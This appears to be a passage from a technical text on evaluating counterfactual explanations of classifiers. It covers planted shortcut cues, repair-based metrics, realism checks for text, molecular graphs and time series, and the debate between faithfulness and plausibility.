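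Classifiers usually use strong, simple cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a simplicity bias. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to rely on the ones that are easy to fit, such as watermarks and background textures. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, explain that once a network can classify most examples confidently from such a cue, its errors on them are small, so further training does little to make it learn the real feature.

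Ordinary test accuracy can't confirm that a network uses the cue, because the test images usually contain the same cue. Suppose the tag matches the label in 95% of both training and test photographs, and an evaluator trains two classifiers:

| | Accuracy when tag and smile match | Accuracy when they conflict | Ordinary test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 97% | 40% | 94% |
| Classifier B | 97% | 96% | 97% |

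Classifier A relies heavily on the tag and classifier B hardly at all, but their ordinary accuracies differ by only three points. Their different reliance on the tag shows up on the conflicting photographs, which have smiles without tags or tags without smiles. A more direct check is to paste the tag onto a photograph, or remove it, and record the classifier's output each time. This check doesn't use a generator, which could distort the result.

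Some cues, such as the view from which an X-ray was taken, are harder to isolate because they can't be pasted onto an existing image. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) links the view to effusion, a build-up of fluid, at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. The audit compares the classifiers' answers on original images, generated images with the view changed, and control images. As the link got stronger, the classifiers' ability to detect effusion fell towards chance on the images with a changed view, but declined more slowly on the originals. The classifiers therefore relied more on the view as it became more predictive.

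A classifier can also follow a cue on most images but not on the one being explained. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both images and text, and plants cues such as a hospital token. It keeps only the inputs on which the classifier verifiably follows a cue, then tests whether explanations find that cue.

To measure how often explanations falsely report the cue, evaluators also need a classifier trained without it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* includes such a control. Its images show items of clothing on photographic backgrounds, with shortcut cues that match one of ten classes at rates of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. A rate of 0.1 makes the cue random, and a clean version of the data has no cue tied to the class.

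### FakeMNIST

In the simplest planted-cue test, only the cue helps predict the label. *ECINN* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) introduces FakeMNIST, which gives every MNIST digit a new random label from 0 to 9 and records that label in a strip of ten pixels at the top left of the image. For label 5, for instance, the sixth pixel is white. The strip covers less than 2% of the image.

In this design, the classifier's error rate nearly confirms that it uses the strip. A classifier that ignored the strip would be wrong about 90% of the time, but the invertible network that Hvilshøj and colleagues trained had an error rate of 0%. The right explanation is also known exactly. It should move the white dot to another position and leave the digit the same.

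In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj and colleagues tested the same three methods on FakeMNIST as on celebrity faces. As before, every column except the target-class rate covers only successful flips:

| Method | Target-class rate | Size of change | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | 68.1% | 11.6 | 252.5 | 88.3% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 84.1% | 47.4 | 310.0 | 55.5% |
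| Invertible network | 100.0% | 6.8 | 0.12 | 99.98% |

They also computed the Label Variation Score, which measures how much a change affects a separate classifier for each label. The invertible network's changes strongly affected the classifier for the planted label but not the one for the handwritten digit. The other two methods affected the planted label less and also altered the digit.

On FakeMNIST, all the measures rank the invertible network first, including the size of the change, which had favoured the pixel search on faces. This is probably because the correct explanation on FakeMNIST is also a very small change. Moving the dot changes only two pixels, while adding makeup to a face changes thousands. A measure that works on FakeMNIST may therefore still fail on faces.

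As in the tests on faces, the methods explain different kinds of network, so the differences in their results may come from the classifiers. Random labels make the digit uninformative, but they don't force a network to ignore the digit's pixels, so the pixel search may have found small, real responses to them. Planting a cue establishes one thing the classifier must be using, but it doesn't rule out responses to other things.

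### A copyright tag, a background and a hospital

FakeMNIST has no real feature competing with the cue. In their 2025 paper, Bender and colleagues used three datasets that do:

- **Tag.** Celebrity photographs have a copyright tag in the bottom right corner that correlates with smiling. The tag is small and always in the same place.
- **Square.** Each image shows a small square on a plain background. The label depends on whether the square is bright or dark, but the background's brightness usually matches it. The background covers far more pixels, so the classifier learns to use it instead.
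- **Tissue.** In images from Camelyon17, a collection of microscope slides, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* notes that scanners and staining differ between hospitals. The cue itself is therefore natural, and only its perfect tie to the label is artificial.

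Cue size matters because a method that penalises widespread changes, as ACE does, may find a tag in a corner but miss a background that fills the picture.

Bender and colleagues measured whether explanations emphasise the right feature with the **dominant rate**:

dominant rate = R_actual / R_true

R_true is how often the dominant feature outweighs its competitor in the classifier's decisions, and R_actual is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactuals. If the background outweighs the square in 80% of cases but changes in only 40% of counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 40/80, or 50%. The ideal is 100%, and a value above that means the explanations overstate the dominant feature. The later unbiasedness score uses a similar ratio but also penalises overstatement.

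The second score, the **gain**, measures whether the explanations help to repair the classifier:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / error before

A simulated user repairs the classifier, using correct labels from an oracle that doesn't rely on the cue. Suppose an explanation removes the tag from a smiling face and the classifier switches to "not smiling". The oracle still labels the face "smiling", so the simulated user adds the image to the training data with that label. After retraining on such images, the classifier is tested on data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 88%, the gain is 0.28/0.40, or 70%. A negative gain means the repair made the classifier worse.

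The table gives the 2025 results for a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with all scores in percent. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful flips that also flip a distilled copy of the classifier:

| Data | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| Tag | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
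| Tag | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| Tag | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| Square | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| Square | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| Square | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Tissue | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| Tissue | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Tissue | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
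| Tissue | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

On the tag data, DiME and SCE had similar flip rates, but about 11% of DiME's attempts flipped both networks, compared with 94% of SCE's. The simulated user learned almost nothing from DiME's images. On the tissue data, DiME had the highest flip rate and SCE the lowest, but SCE had the highest gain and DiME's explanations made the classifier slightly worse.

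ACE had the opposite problem on Square. Its non-adversarial rate was perfect, but it flipped only 3.4% of decisions, too few to repair anything. It did much better on the tag data, where the cue is small.

A version of SCE without its penalty for widespread changes shows why the dominant rate is needed. On Square, this version flipped every decision, and 93.6% of the flips also worked on the distilled copy. But its dominant rate was 25.8%, so most of its explanations did not put the change where the classifier's main reason lay. Its gain was 68.7, against 93.4 for the full method.

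### How far to trust the gain

In their October 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues treat the gain as the most important score. A universal adversarial pattern can pass their other tests, but the retrained classifier learns nothing from it. The gain also depends on accuracy on real images that no generator has altered.

The same paper repeats the Square test with four random seeds, and the gains of three methods are very different from those of 2025:

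| Method | Gain in 2025 | Gain in 2026, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.0 | 38.8 (38.8) |
| DiME | 9.3 | 69.1 (3.5) |
| FastDiME | −3.3 | 66.3 (7.4) |
| SCE | 93.4 | 90.6 (1.0) |

SCE still leads, but by a much smaller margin. About 9% of DiME's attempts flipped both networks in 2025 and 8% did in 2026, so its explanations do not seem to have improved much. The repair procedure probably accounts for much of the increase. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable examples may be enough for a large improvement on simple data. ACE's standard deviation is as large as its mean, which would happen if two runs had no gain and two had a gain of about 78, so one run of such a test can be badly misleading.

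The gain also measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. A program that added and removed tags at random, without using the classifier, could also produce good images for retraining. An explanation that correctly shows the classifier responding to a real smile reveals no error, so it contributes little to the gain. An evaluator can find out how much the explanations themselves help by repeating the repair with the same number of images altered without the classifier.

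### A smile classifier trained on gender-biased faces

A planted cue can also be a feature of the face itself. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla and colleagues trained a smile classifier on photographs in which all the smiling people were men. They trained a second classifier on photographs with an even distribution of men and women. They then generated explanations for both and used a separate gender classifier to count how often the apparent gender changed:

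| Requested change | Biased classifier | Unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Towards smiling | 12% | 7% |
| Towards not smiling | 35% | 8% |

The bias is clear only when the explanations remove a smile. For the biased classifier, 82% of the faces that lost a smile looked female, while 52% of those that gained one looked male, barely more than the 48% for the unbiased classifier. An auditor who looked only at explanations that added a smile could easily have missed the bias.

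The unbiased classifier's 7% and 8% are a useful baseline because they include the gender classifier's errors and changes that the generator makes for no reason. Subtracting them leaves 5 and 27 percentage points. Whether 27 points is a good result depends on how much the biased classifier relied on gender. If changing the gender alone would have flipped most of its decisions, the explanations understated the bias.

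Singla and colleagues also tested whether people would notice the bias. They showed crowd workers explanations of 200 faces for each classifier and asked whether only the smile was changing, or both the smile and the gender. Eight workers voted on each face. For the biased classifier, the answer was "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time, so the workers usually missed the bias. For the unbiased classifier, the answer was always "smile".

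The study's overall accuracy of 93.75% does not show this result because Singla and colleagues counted "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers, so workers who noticed the change of gender lowered the score. Agreement between workers was also very low, with a kappa of 0.09 for the biased classifier, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Singla and colleagues thought the change of gender was too gradual to notice easily. The change was much more visible when they placed the explanations for the two classifiers side by side, but an auditor rarely has an unbiased classifier for comparison.

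### Generators trained on the same biased data

Singla and colleagues note that a GAN trained on biased data will reflect the bias. If their generator learned from photographs in which only men smiled, it may have changed the gender partly for that reason, regardless of what the classifier used. An explanation can therefore show the planted cue without revealing anything about the classifier.

A classifier and a generator may learn different things from the same data. Li and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier can learn only the cue, while a generator that learns to draw each class has to model both the cue and the real feature. They turned such generators into classifiers by choosing the class under which an image was most likely. In a test on photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds, the generative classifier was 79.4% accurate on the group of images where it did worst,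 compared with 32.2% for an ordinary classifier on its own worst group. An explanation from such a generator might change both the bird and the background, even if the ordinary classifier responds only to the background.

A perfect correlation between cue and label can also limit the generator. If it were trained only on the tissue images above, its training data would include no malignant samples from the second hospital, so it might be unable to change the staining without also changing the tissue. Its explanations then couldn't show which of the two changes flipped the decision. A generator may also be unable to draw a cue that is missing from its training data, such as a copyright tag, even if the classifier uses nothing else.

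Evaluators who planted the cue themselves can separate these effects, because they can also create data in which the tag appears at random. They can then combine classifiers and generators as follows:

| Classifier | Tags in the generator's training data | Explanations often change the tag | Explanations rarely change the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the tag | Random | They reveal the cue | They miss the cue |
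| Uses the tag | Tied to smiling | They reveal the cue, or the generator adds it by itself | They miss the cue |
| Ignores the tag | Tied to smiling | The generator adds the cue by itself | The generator doesn't add the cue by itself |

The last row is the control for the row above it. If explanations change the tag in 60% of cases for a classifier that uses the tag and in 55% for one that ignores it, the generator causes most of the changes.

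Repaired classifiers need a similar safeguard. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* uses generated X-rays to make classifiers less dependent on the view, then audits them with an independent generator, because the classifiers might only have adapted to images from the generator that produced their training data.

### From planted cues to natural ones

Some cues already present in real data closely resemble planted ones. Delzer and Bender list a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph and a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in X-rays. An explanation method that misses a planted tag will probably miss cues like these too.

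Success on planted cues carries over less well to natural ones, because planted cues are usually simple, strong and few, while natural cues can be weak, spread across the image or mixed with the real feature. In 2025, SCE's gain was 93.4 on Square but 22.0 on tissue, where the cue is a real difference between hospitals. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the kind of cue may not account for the whole drop.

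In their October 2026 paper, Bender and colleagues test a planted cue and a natural one with the same method. Their system edits one component of an image's representation at a time and can rank the components by how often editing each one flips the classifier's decision. For the planted cue, they filtered photographs of fireboats and lifeboats so that a jet of water predicted the label. For the natural cue, they used unfiltered photographs of railway freight and passenger cars.

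| | Fireboat or lifeboat (planted) | Freight or passenger car (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Water jet | Rail tracks |
| Rank among components | 1st | 2nd |
| Verified flips | 92 | 40 |
| Accuracy before and after repair | 95.5% to 98.1% | 96.4% to 97.2% |
| Gain | 58.4 | 21.6 |

The system found both cues, but the planted one was easier to find because Bender and colleagues had used one of the system's own components to select the photographs with water jets. The system was therefore certain to have a component for that cue, which wouldn't be guaranteed in practice. They describe finding it as a check on the ranking rather than a discovery.

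The natural cue was also harder to interpret. The edits for rail tracks often redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, and sometimes left no railway car. Because this cue had not been planted, the paper's first author had to judge which components were misleading. The classifier had misclassified only 2 of the 45 test photographs with tracks, so there were few errors to confirm that judgement.

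Evaluators can make planted tests more realistic by using several cues that differ in size, strength and position, including some that overlap with the real feature. They should choose the cues independently of the explanation method's components and report results for each cue separately. An average over the tag and Square data would hide that ACE was moderately useful on one and useless on the other.

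## Applying the checks to text, graphs and time series

Flip rates, second classifiers and joint pass rates depend on the classifier's answers rather than the format of its input, so they work unchanged on text, graphs and time series. FID, LPIPS and pixel distances are designed for images, so each of these other data types needs its own measures of realism and edit size. Each also has its own pitfall when the evaluator runs the example through the classifier again.

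### Text

For text, the classifier being explained is often a language model prompted to choose between answers, and the same model can write the counterfactual. The evaluator then has to test the edited text in a new conversation, because in the original one the model's input still includes its first answer and the request for an edit, which could influence its second answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven language models on three tasks. The models had to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each task used only two to four features, so Mayne and colleagues could list every combination. The income task had 80 ages and 24 levels of education, or 1,920 descriptions. The test had three steps:

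1. Put every combination into a fixed text template and record the model's answer.
2. Continue each conversation by prompting the model to revise the description so that it would have given the other answer.
3. Look up the answer that the model gave to the revised description in step 1.

The lookup works like a query in a new context, because the conversations in step 1 contained no request for an edit.

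With the full list of answers, one can also find the closest description that would have changed the answer, which is impossible for free text. Mayne and colleagues measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. Suppose a model answers "below $50,000" for a 25-year-old with an associate's degree, and the closest description that gets the other answer is a 29-year-old with the same degree. Ages span 79 years, so the distance is (4/79 + 0)/2 ≈ 0.03. If the model instead proposes a 45-year-old with a master's degree, two steps higher out of a possible 23, the distance is (20/79 + 2/23)/2 ≈ 0.17. The excess distance is the difference, 0.14.

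Mayne and colleagues used two prompts, one for any counterfactual and one for the smallest possible. The table averages their results over the seven models, and the excess distance covers only successful flips:

| Task | Any edit: flip rate | Any edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: flip rate | Smallest edit: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
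| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

When the models were free to choose the size of the edit, they changed more than necessary. When o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had to edit a house to raise its value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet and four floors, in 46% of cases. That edit would change the answer of almost any house-price classifier, so it reveals very little about o3. When the prompt demanded the smallest edit, the models usually made one too small to cross the decision boundary. These edits are more misleading, because a user who trusts them will believe that a small change would have been enough.

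Unstable answers don't explain the failures. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed edits still failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures either, since the three reasoning models almost always identified the closest of four options. In 30 reasoning traces from one of these models, they found no attempt to predict the model's own answer. Prompting the model to make that prediction raised its flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%. All seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

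Six of the seven models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes answers nearly repeatable. In ordinary use, the same prompt can produce different outputs. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, point out that rerunning an unchanged prompt can therefore produce the desired change. If a prompt leads to toxic text 40% of the time, rerunning it once after a toxic output will appear to fix the problem 60% of the time. The evaluator should therefore run the original and edited prompts many times each and compare how often they produce the unwanted output.

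Goethals and colleagues mainly replace words with underscores to find which ones matter. The resulting prompts don't look like real ones, so this method does not preserve data consistency.

**Fluency.** For realism, evaluators can measure how predictable a text is to a language model, which gives each word a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities over n words:

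perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

Lower perplexity means more fluent text. If the words of a four-word sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1, the perplexity is about 5.6. A misspelling that lowers the last probability to 0.00001 raises the perplexity to about 56. Perplexity can therefore be used to detect adversarial edits that rely on typing errors or strange symbols.

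Low perplexity is much weaker evidence that an example resembles the classifier's data when a language model wrote the example. Training a language model largely consists of raising the probability it gives to real text, so nearly everything it writes is predictable, both to itself and to other models trained on similar text. Low perplexity then shows only that the generator writes well. In the income task, the fixed template makes every description equally grammatical, including implausible ones such as that of a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

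Real inputs may also be less fluent than the counterfactual. A nurse's notes contain abbreviations and fragments, and a polished version could have a lower perplexity than any real note. The polishing itself might even change the classifier's decision. To test for this, the evaluator can have the generator rewrite the query without changing its meaning, then run the rewrite through the classifier. Perplexity also needs both a lower and an upper limit, based on held-out real texts. Detecting contradictory facts requires explicit rules or a reader who knows the field.

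**Size of the edit.** The simplest measure is the share of words that the edit inserts, deletes or replaces. Adding "not" changes only one word but reverses a sentence's meaning, so the evaluator should also compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Mayne and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with an embedding distance. One model's excess distance was 0.58 when it could choose any edit and 0.13 when it was asked for a small one, so the trade-off doesn't depend on their original measure.

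### Graphs

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A model-level explanation is a new graph that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high probability, and the evaluator uses that probability to check agreement with the classifier. Unlike a counterfactual, the explanation has no query, so the evaluator doesn't measure closeness.

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) generated 1,000 explanation graphs for each class of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The average target-class probability was 1.000 for both classes. To keep the graphs realistic, the method's objective includes a term that pulls the classifier's internal representation of each graph towards the class average. Without this term, the explanation for the mutation-causing class scored higher but lost the nitro groups that characterise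 the class.

A similarity computed inside the explained classifier misses the same flaws that the classifier misses. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) shows two meaningless graphs with target-class probabilities near 100% and similarities above 0.9. One connects almost every pair of nodes, and the other is a single chain.

They remedy this by counting edges per node, x = e/n. For real molecules of the class, x has a mean μ of 1.12 and a standard deviation σ of 0.044. They reject any graph whose x is more than three standard deviations from the mean, so x must lie between 0.99 and 1.25. A chain of ten atoms has nine edges, so its x of 0.9 is too low. Eight atoms all joined to each other have 28 edges, so their x of 3.5 is far too high.

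Yue and colleagues also combine the similarity s, the target-class probability p and a degree score d = exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) into one number, v = ∛(s·p·d). Unlike a weighted sum, v falls towards zero when any one of the three does. But v can still be high when one score is moderately low. A graph with s = d = 1 and p = 0.5 scores 0.79, so separate thresholds for s, p and d are safer.

**Comparing whole sets.** The graph equivalent of FID compares the statistics of generated and real graphs. *D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used three: the number of edges at each node (degree), how often a node's neighbours are also joined to each other (clustering), and a set of numbers computed from the graph's matrix that reflects its overall shape (the spectrum). The paper added up the maximum mean discrepancies for the three statistics. Its method, a diffusion model that adds and removes edges,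 had the lowest total on two of three molecule datasets and the second lowest on the third. On BBBP, one of the two where it came first, it scored 0.086 and the next best method scored 0.111.

Few molecules contain triangles of atoms, so clustering hardly separates the methods, and several scored 0.0000. Chen and colleagues also compared the counterfactuals with the original test graphs rather than with the target class. Unchanged queries would therefore get a perfect score, as they do when FID is computed against the queries.

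These statistics also don't account for what the nodes represent. Replacing one carbon atom in benzene's six-carbon ring with nitrogen gives pyridine, a real chemical, but replacing it with fluorine gives an impossible molecule. Fluorine forms only one bond, and an atom in a ring needs at least two. If hydrogen atoms are left out, the three graphs have identical degrees, clustering and spectra. Rejecting the fluorine version requires a valence rule, which limits how many bonds each kind of atom can form.

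*Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* applies such rules with RDKit, a chemistry program. The paper compares several methods on one classifier of mutation-causing molecules, and confirms flips with a separately distilled network:

| Method | Flip rate | Flips both networks | Flips both and is a valid molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 55.8% | 0.2% |
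| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |

GDCE-I, the paper's own method, is a diffusion model that can also change atom and bond types. The paper defines the last column in two ways, one of which counts every valid molecule. The heading here uses the stricter definition, which fits the figures because they never exceed those in the previous column.

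XPlore would look excellent on flip rate alone, but only one attempt in twenty passes all the checks. CF² shows the limits of the valence rule. Nearly all its confirmed flips pass because it only deletes bonds, which rarely gives an atom too many. But it removes about 60% of the bonds and can leave a molecule in fragments. *GCFX* (2026) found that CLEAR, a graph explainer unrelated to the image method of that name, reached high target-class probabilities with nonsensical fragments.

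D4Explainer's flip rate is low partly because edges were rounded to present or absent in the comparison before flips were counted. Some methods work with fractional edges, so a bond can be 0.6 present, and D4Explainer originally counted flips on such graphs. Evaluators should round the edges first, for the same reason that they should test an image in its saved form.

The trade-off between agreement and realism appears on graphs too. As GDCE-I's guidance strength increased from 1 to 3 to 5, its flip rate rose from 74.0% to 97.0% to 99.8%. The share of attempts that both flipped the decision and produced a valid molecule rose from 63.0% to 81.6%, then fell to 77.4%.

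An evaluator can also test a graph explanation by building new inputs from it. Wang and Shen explained a classifier that was 99.6% accurate at recognising small patterns inside larger graphs. The explanation for one pattern, House-X, didn't match the real shape, which suggested that the classifier followed a looser rule. They drew eight false patterns that fitted this rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55% and 88% of the graphs as House-X. A realism check alone might have rejected the explanation, even though it revealed a real flaw in the classifier.

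### Time series

In a time series, each reading depends on earlier ones. *Navigating Time's Possibilities* and other work from 2026 warn that treating every reading as a separate feature can break this dependence, even when each change is small. Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, describe methods that avoid scattered changes by copying a whole segment from a real recording of the target class. The segment is realistic by itself but may not fit the readings around it.

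In this invented example, the query is one cycle of a smooth wave with eight readings. The explanation replaces the second to sixth readings with a piece of the same wave, a quarter of a cycle late:

| | Query | Spliced series |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1, −0.71 | 0, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1, 0.71, −1, −0.71 |
| Mean and variance | 0 and 0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Largest step between readings | 0.71 | 1.71 |
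| Autocorrelation at lag 1 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Power at the original frequency | 100% | 62.5% |

Both series contain exactly the same eight values, so any check that ignores their order would miss the splice. Autocorrelation measures how closely readings k steps apart follow each other:

ρ(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here x̄ is the mean. The splice halves ρ(1), because the series now drops suddenly from 0.71 to −1. The power spectrum divides the variation among waves of different frequencies, and the drop moves 37.5% of it from the original wave to faster ones. This check suits the bearing recordings discussed earlier, because a damaged bearing produces impacts at regular intervals.

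As with images, held-out recordings of the target class can set upper and lower limits for these measures. Testing many lags separately would be too strict, because with ten independent lags and a 95% threshold for each, about 40% of real recordings would fail at least one test. A single distance that combines all the lags avoids this. Recordings with several channels, such as heart rate and blood pressure, also need a check on how the channels vary together.

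Autocorrelation and the power spectrum can't distinguish a heartbeat from the same heartbeat played backwards, although no heart produces the reversed version. Comparing shapes directly can catch this. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) uses the average distance to the nearest target-class recordings under dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two series. The alignment reduces the effect of harmless timing differences, but it can also hide a meaningful one, such as a long pause between heartbeats. The paper's method minimises a smooth version of the same distance, so the measure probably favours it.

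Published results rarely isolate temporal dependence. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested an autoencoder-based method on radar recordings of hand gestures and on the pen movements of handwritten letters. The method improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods, and people gave it the highest interpretability scores. That percentage doesn't show whether the improvement came from better timing, smoother curves or more typical values. Schlegel and Seidl note that the lack of a common measure of temporal realism makes papers hard to compare. GRAIL's conflicting results for redrawn and spliced signals also show how much the choice of test can matter.

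An evaluator should measure where an edit changes a time series as well as how large the edit is. Schlegel and Seidl describe two counterfactuals at the same distance from the query, one with a single shifted segment and the other with rapid noise throughout. The first is much easier to interpret, so the evaluator should report the number and length of the changed segments along with the distance.

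### Where a rule or an expert is necessary

Statistical measures can show that an example is unusual, but some impossible examples look statistically ordinary. Rules can exclude those that someone has thought of in advance, and an expert has to judge the rest:

| Data | Statistical check | Domain rule | Question for an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Perplexity within the range of real texts | Ages, dates and qualifications are compatible | Would anyone in this field write this about a real case? |
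| Molecules | Degrees, clustering and spectrum | Valence, and no loose fragments | Is the molecule stable, and could a chemist make it? |
| Other graphs | The same graph statistics | Often none | Does the graph describe a possible network? |
| Time series | Autocorrelation, spectrum and distance to real recordings | Physical limits on values and on how fast they change | Could this heart or machine produce this signal? |

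Having experts review thousands of examples is too slow and expensive. The evaluator can instead apply the statistical checks and rules to every example, then show an expert a random sample of those that pass, mixed with real examples. If the expert rejects many more generated examples than real ones, the automatic checks are missing flaws in the generated examples, and the evaluator may be able to turn the expert's reasons into a new rule.

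## When people prefer an explanation the classifier does not support

Suppose a hospital's classifier has learned to detect pneumonia from a small mark that one scanner prints in the corner of its X-rays. The scanner is in the emergency department, so most of its patients are ill. A doctor asks why the classifier labelled one X-ray diseased and gets two explanations, each an edited copy of the X-ray that the classifier labels healthy. Explanation A erases the mark and leaves a grey smudge in its place. Explanation B clears the cloudy area from the lung, as the doctor would expect from a textbook, and looks like a real X-ray. The doctor believes B and thinks A is a software fault.

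But B has lost the mark too, because the generator learned what healthy chests look like from X-rays that rarely carry it. An evaluator can find out which change matters by making each one separately. These are invented probabilities of disease:

| | Mark present | Mark absent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lung | 0.92 (the query) | 0.11 (explanation A) |
| Clear lung | 0.88 | 0.07 (explanation B) |

Clearing the lung lowers the probability by 0.04, and removing the mark lowers it by 0.81. B is plausible and realistic, and it agrees with the classifier, but it gives the doctor the wrong reason for the classifier's decision. If the doctor believes B, they will expect the classifier to detect pneumonia on an X-ray from another scanner, where the classifier will probably miss it.

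### From a distinction to an argument

Many later papers take the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which drew on earlier work. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on a reason the model never used. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case.

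They concluded that a test of faithfulness should not ask people how good an explanation is. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also ruled out comparisons with the reasons human annotators give for the correct answer, because an explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. They did not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and asked instead for measures of how faithful a method is.

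*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone who asks about a model's decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded that it was right. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a film review classifier with two parts. The first selects a few words from the review, and the second classifies the review from those words alone. The developers have trained the selector to imitate the reasons people give, but it has also learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It therefore treats a mostly favourable review of a film about Iran as negative. Because people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, the selector instead passes on the word "disappointed", which the reviewer used about the film being so short. Training for plausibility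 has thus hidden the real reason from the user, who sees an innocent misreading even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer.

An explanation's plausibility can't substitute for its faithfulness to the model. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) observes that human knowledge of a task exists independently of the model, so comparing an explanation with that knowledge can't reveal how the model works. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) cites a related warning that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable may only measure the model's accuracy. An accurate classifier tends to use sensible features, so even a poor explanation method will often pick out sensible ones.

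*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) recommends against using plausibility to evaluate or improve explanation methods. ("XAI" is short for explainable artificial intelligence.) Its main objection is that plausible explanations of wrong answers encourage users to accept the mistake. Of 181 papers that proposed an explanation method between 2014 and 2020 and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 used plausibility, more than used any other criterion.

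The paper also proves a limit on what convincing explanations can achieve. In a simple version, a doctor alone has accuracy h, the classifier has accuracy m, and the doctor accepts the classifier's answer with probability p. If explanations are equally convincing for right and wrong answers, p is the same for both, and together they have an accuracy of

p·m + (1 − p)·h

This is never higher than the better of h and m. For example, it is 83.5% when h = 80%, m = 85% and p = 70%. To do better than either alone, the doctor has to accept right answers more often than wrong ones. If the doctor accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, their joint accuracy rises to about 91%.

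An explanation that looks convincing only when the classifier is right is not necessarily a good one. Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions with this system because the punctuation warns them not to trust the classifier, but they learn nothing true about the classifier's reasons. The 2023 paper avoids this problem by assuming that the explanations are already reasonably truthful. Better decisions are therefore poor evidence of faithfulness, but they are a benefit to look for once an evaluator has established it.

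### The case for keeping plausibility

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) defends plausibility as a clinical requirement alongside faithfulness. Doctors need faithful explanations to learn when a model works, and they use their sense of what is plausible to catch its errors. In the opening case, a doctor who learns that the classifier relied on a scanner mark can dismiss the diagnosis as baseless. But if a developer has already chosen B because it seems plausible, the doctor never sees A and has no reason to be suspicious. Developers should therefore let doctors judge whether the classifier's reason is plausible, and not select explanations on that basis themselves.

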